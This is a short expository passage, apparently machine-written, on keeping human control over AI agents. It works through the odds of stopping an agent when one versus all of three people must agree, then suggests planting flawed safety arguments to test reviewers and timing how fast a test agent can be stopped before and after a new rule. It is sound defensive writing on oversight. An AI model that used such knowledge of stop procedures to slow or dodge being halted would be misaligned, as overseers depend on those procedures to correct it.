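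Whether adding people weakens control depends on what they can do. Suppose three people share responsibility for stopping agents, and each is independently available within half an hour 80 percent of the time. If all three must agree, they can stop an agent within half an hour only 51 percent of the time, compared with more than 99 percent if any one of them can stop it alone. The second arrangement adds people without weakening control, though it will produce more mistaken stops. Restarting an agent should require more people to agree than stopping it.

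A safety argument could easily become a formality. If reviewers have approved every argument for a year, either the work has been excellent or nobody feels able to refuse. A company can find out which by giving reviewers an argument with a deliberate flaw.

The same approach works for the whole set of measures. Before introducing a new rule, a manager can time how long the night-shift reviewer takes to stop a harmless test agent, then repeat the test a month after the rule takes effect. If stopping the agent takes longer the second time, the rule has probably reduced control, even if it has added to the company's safety framework.
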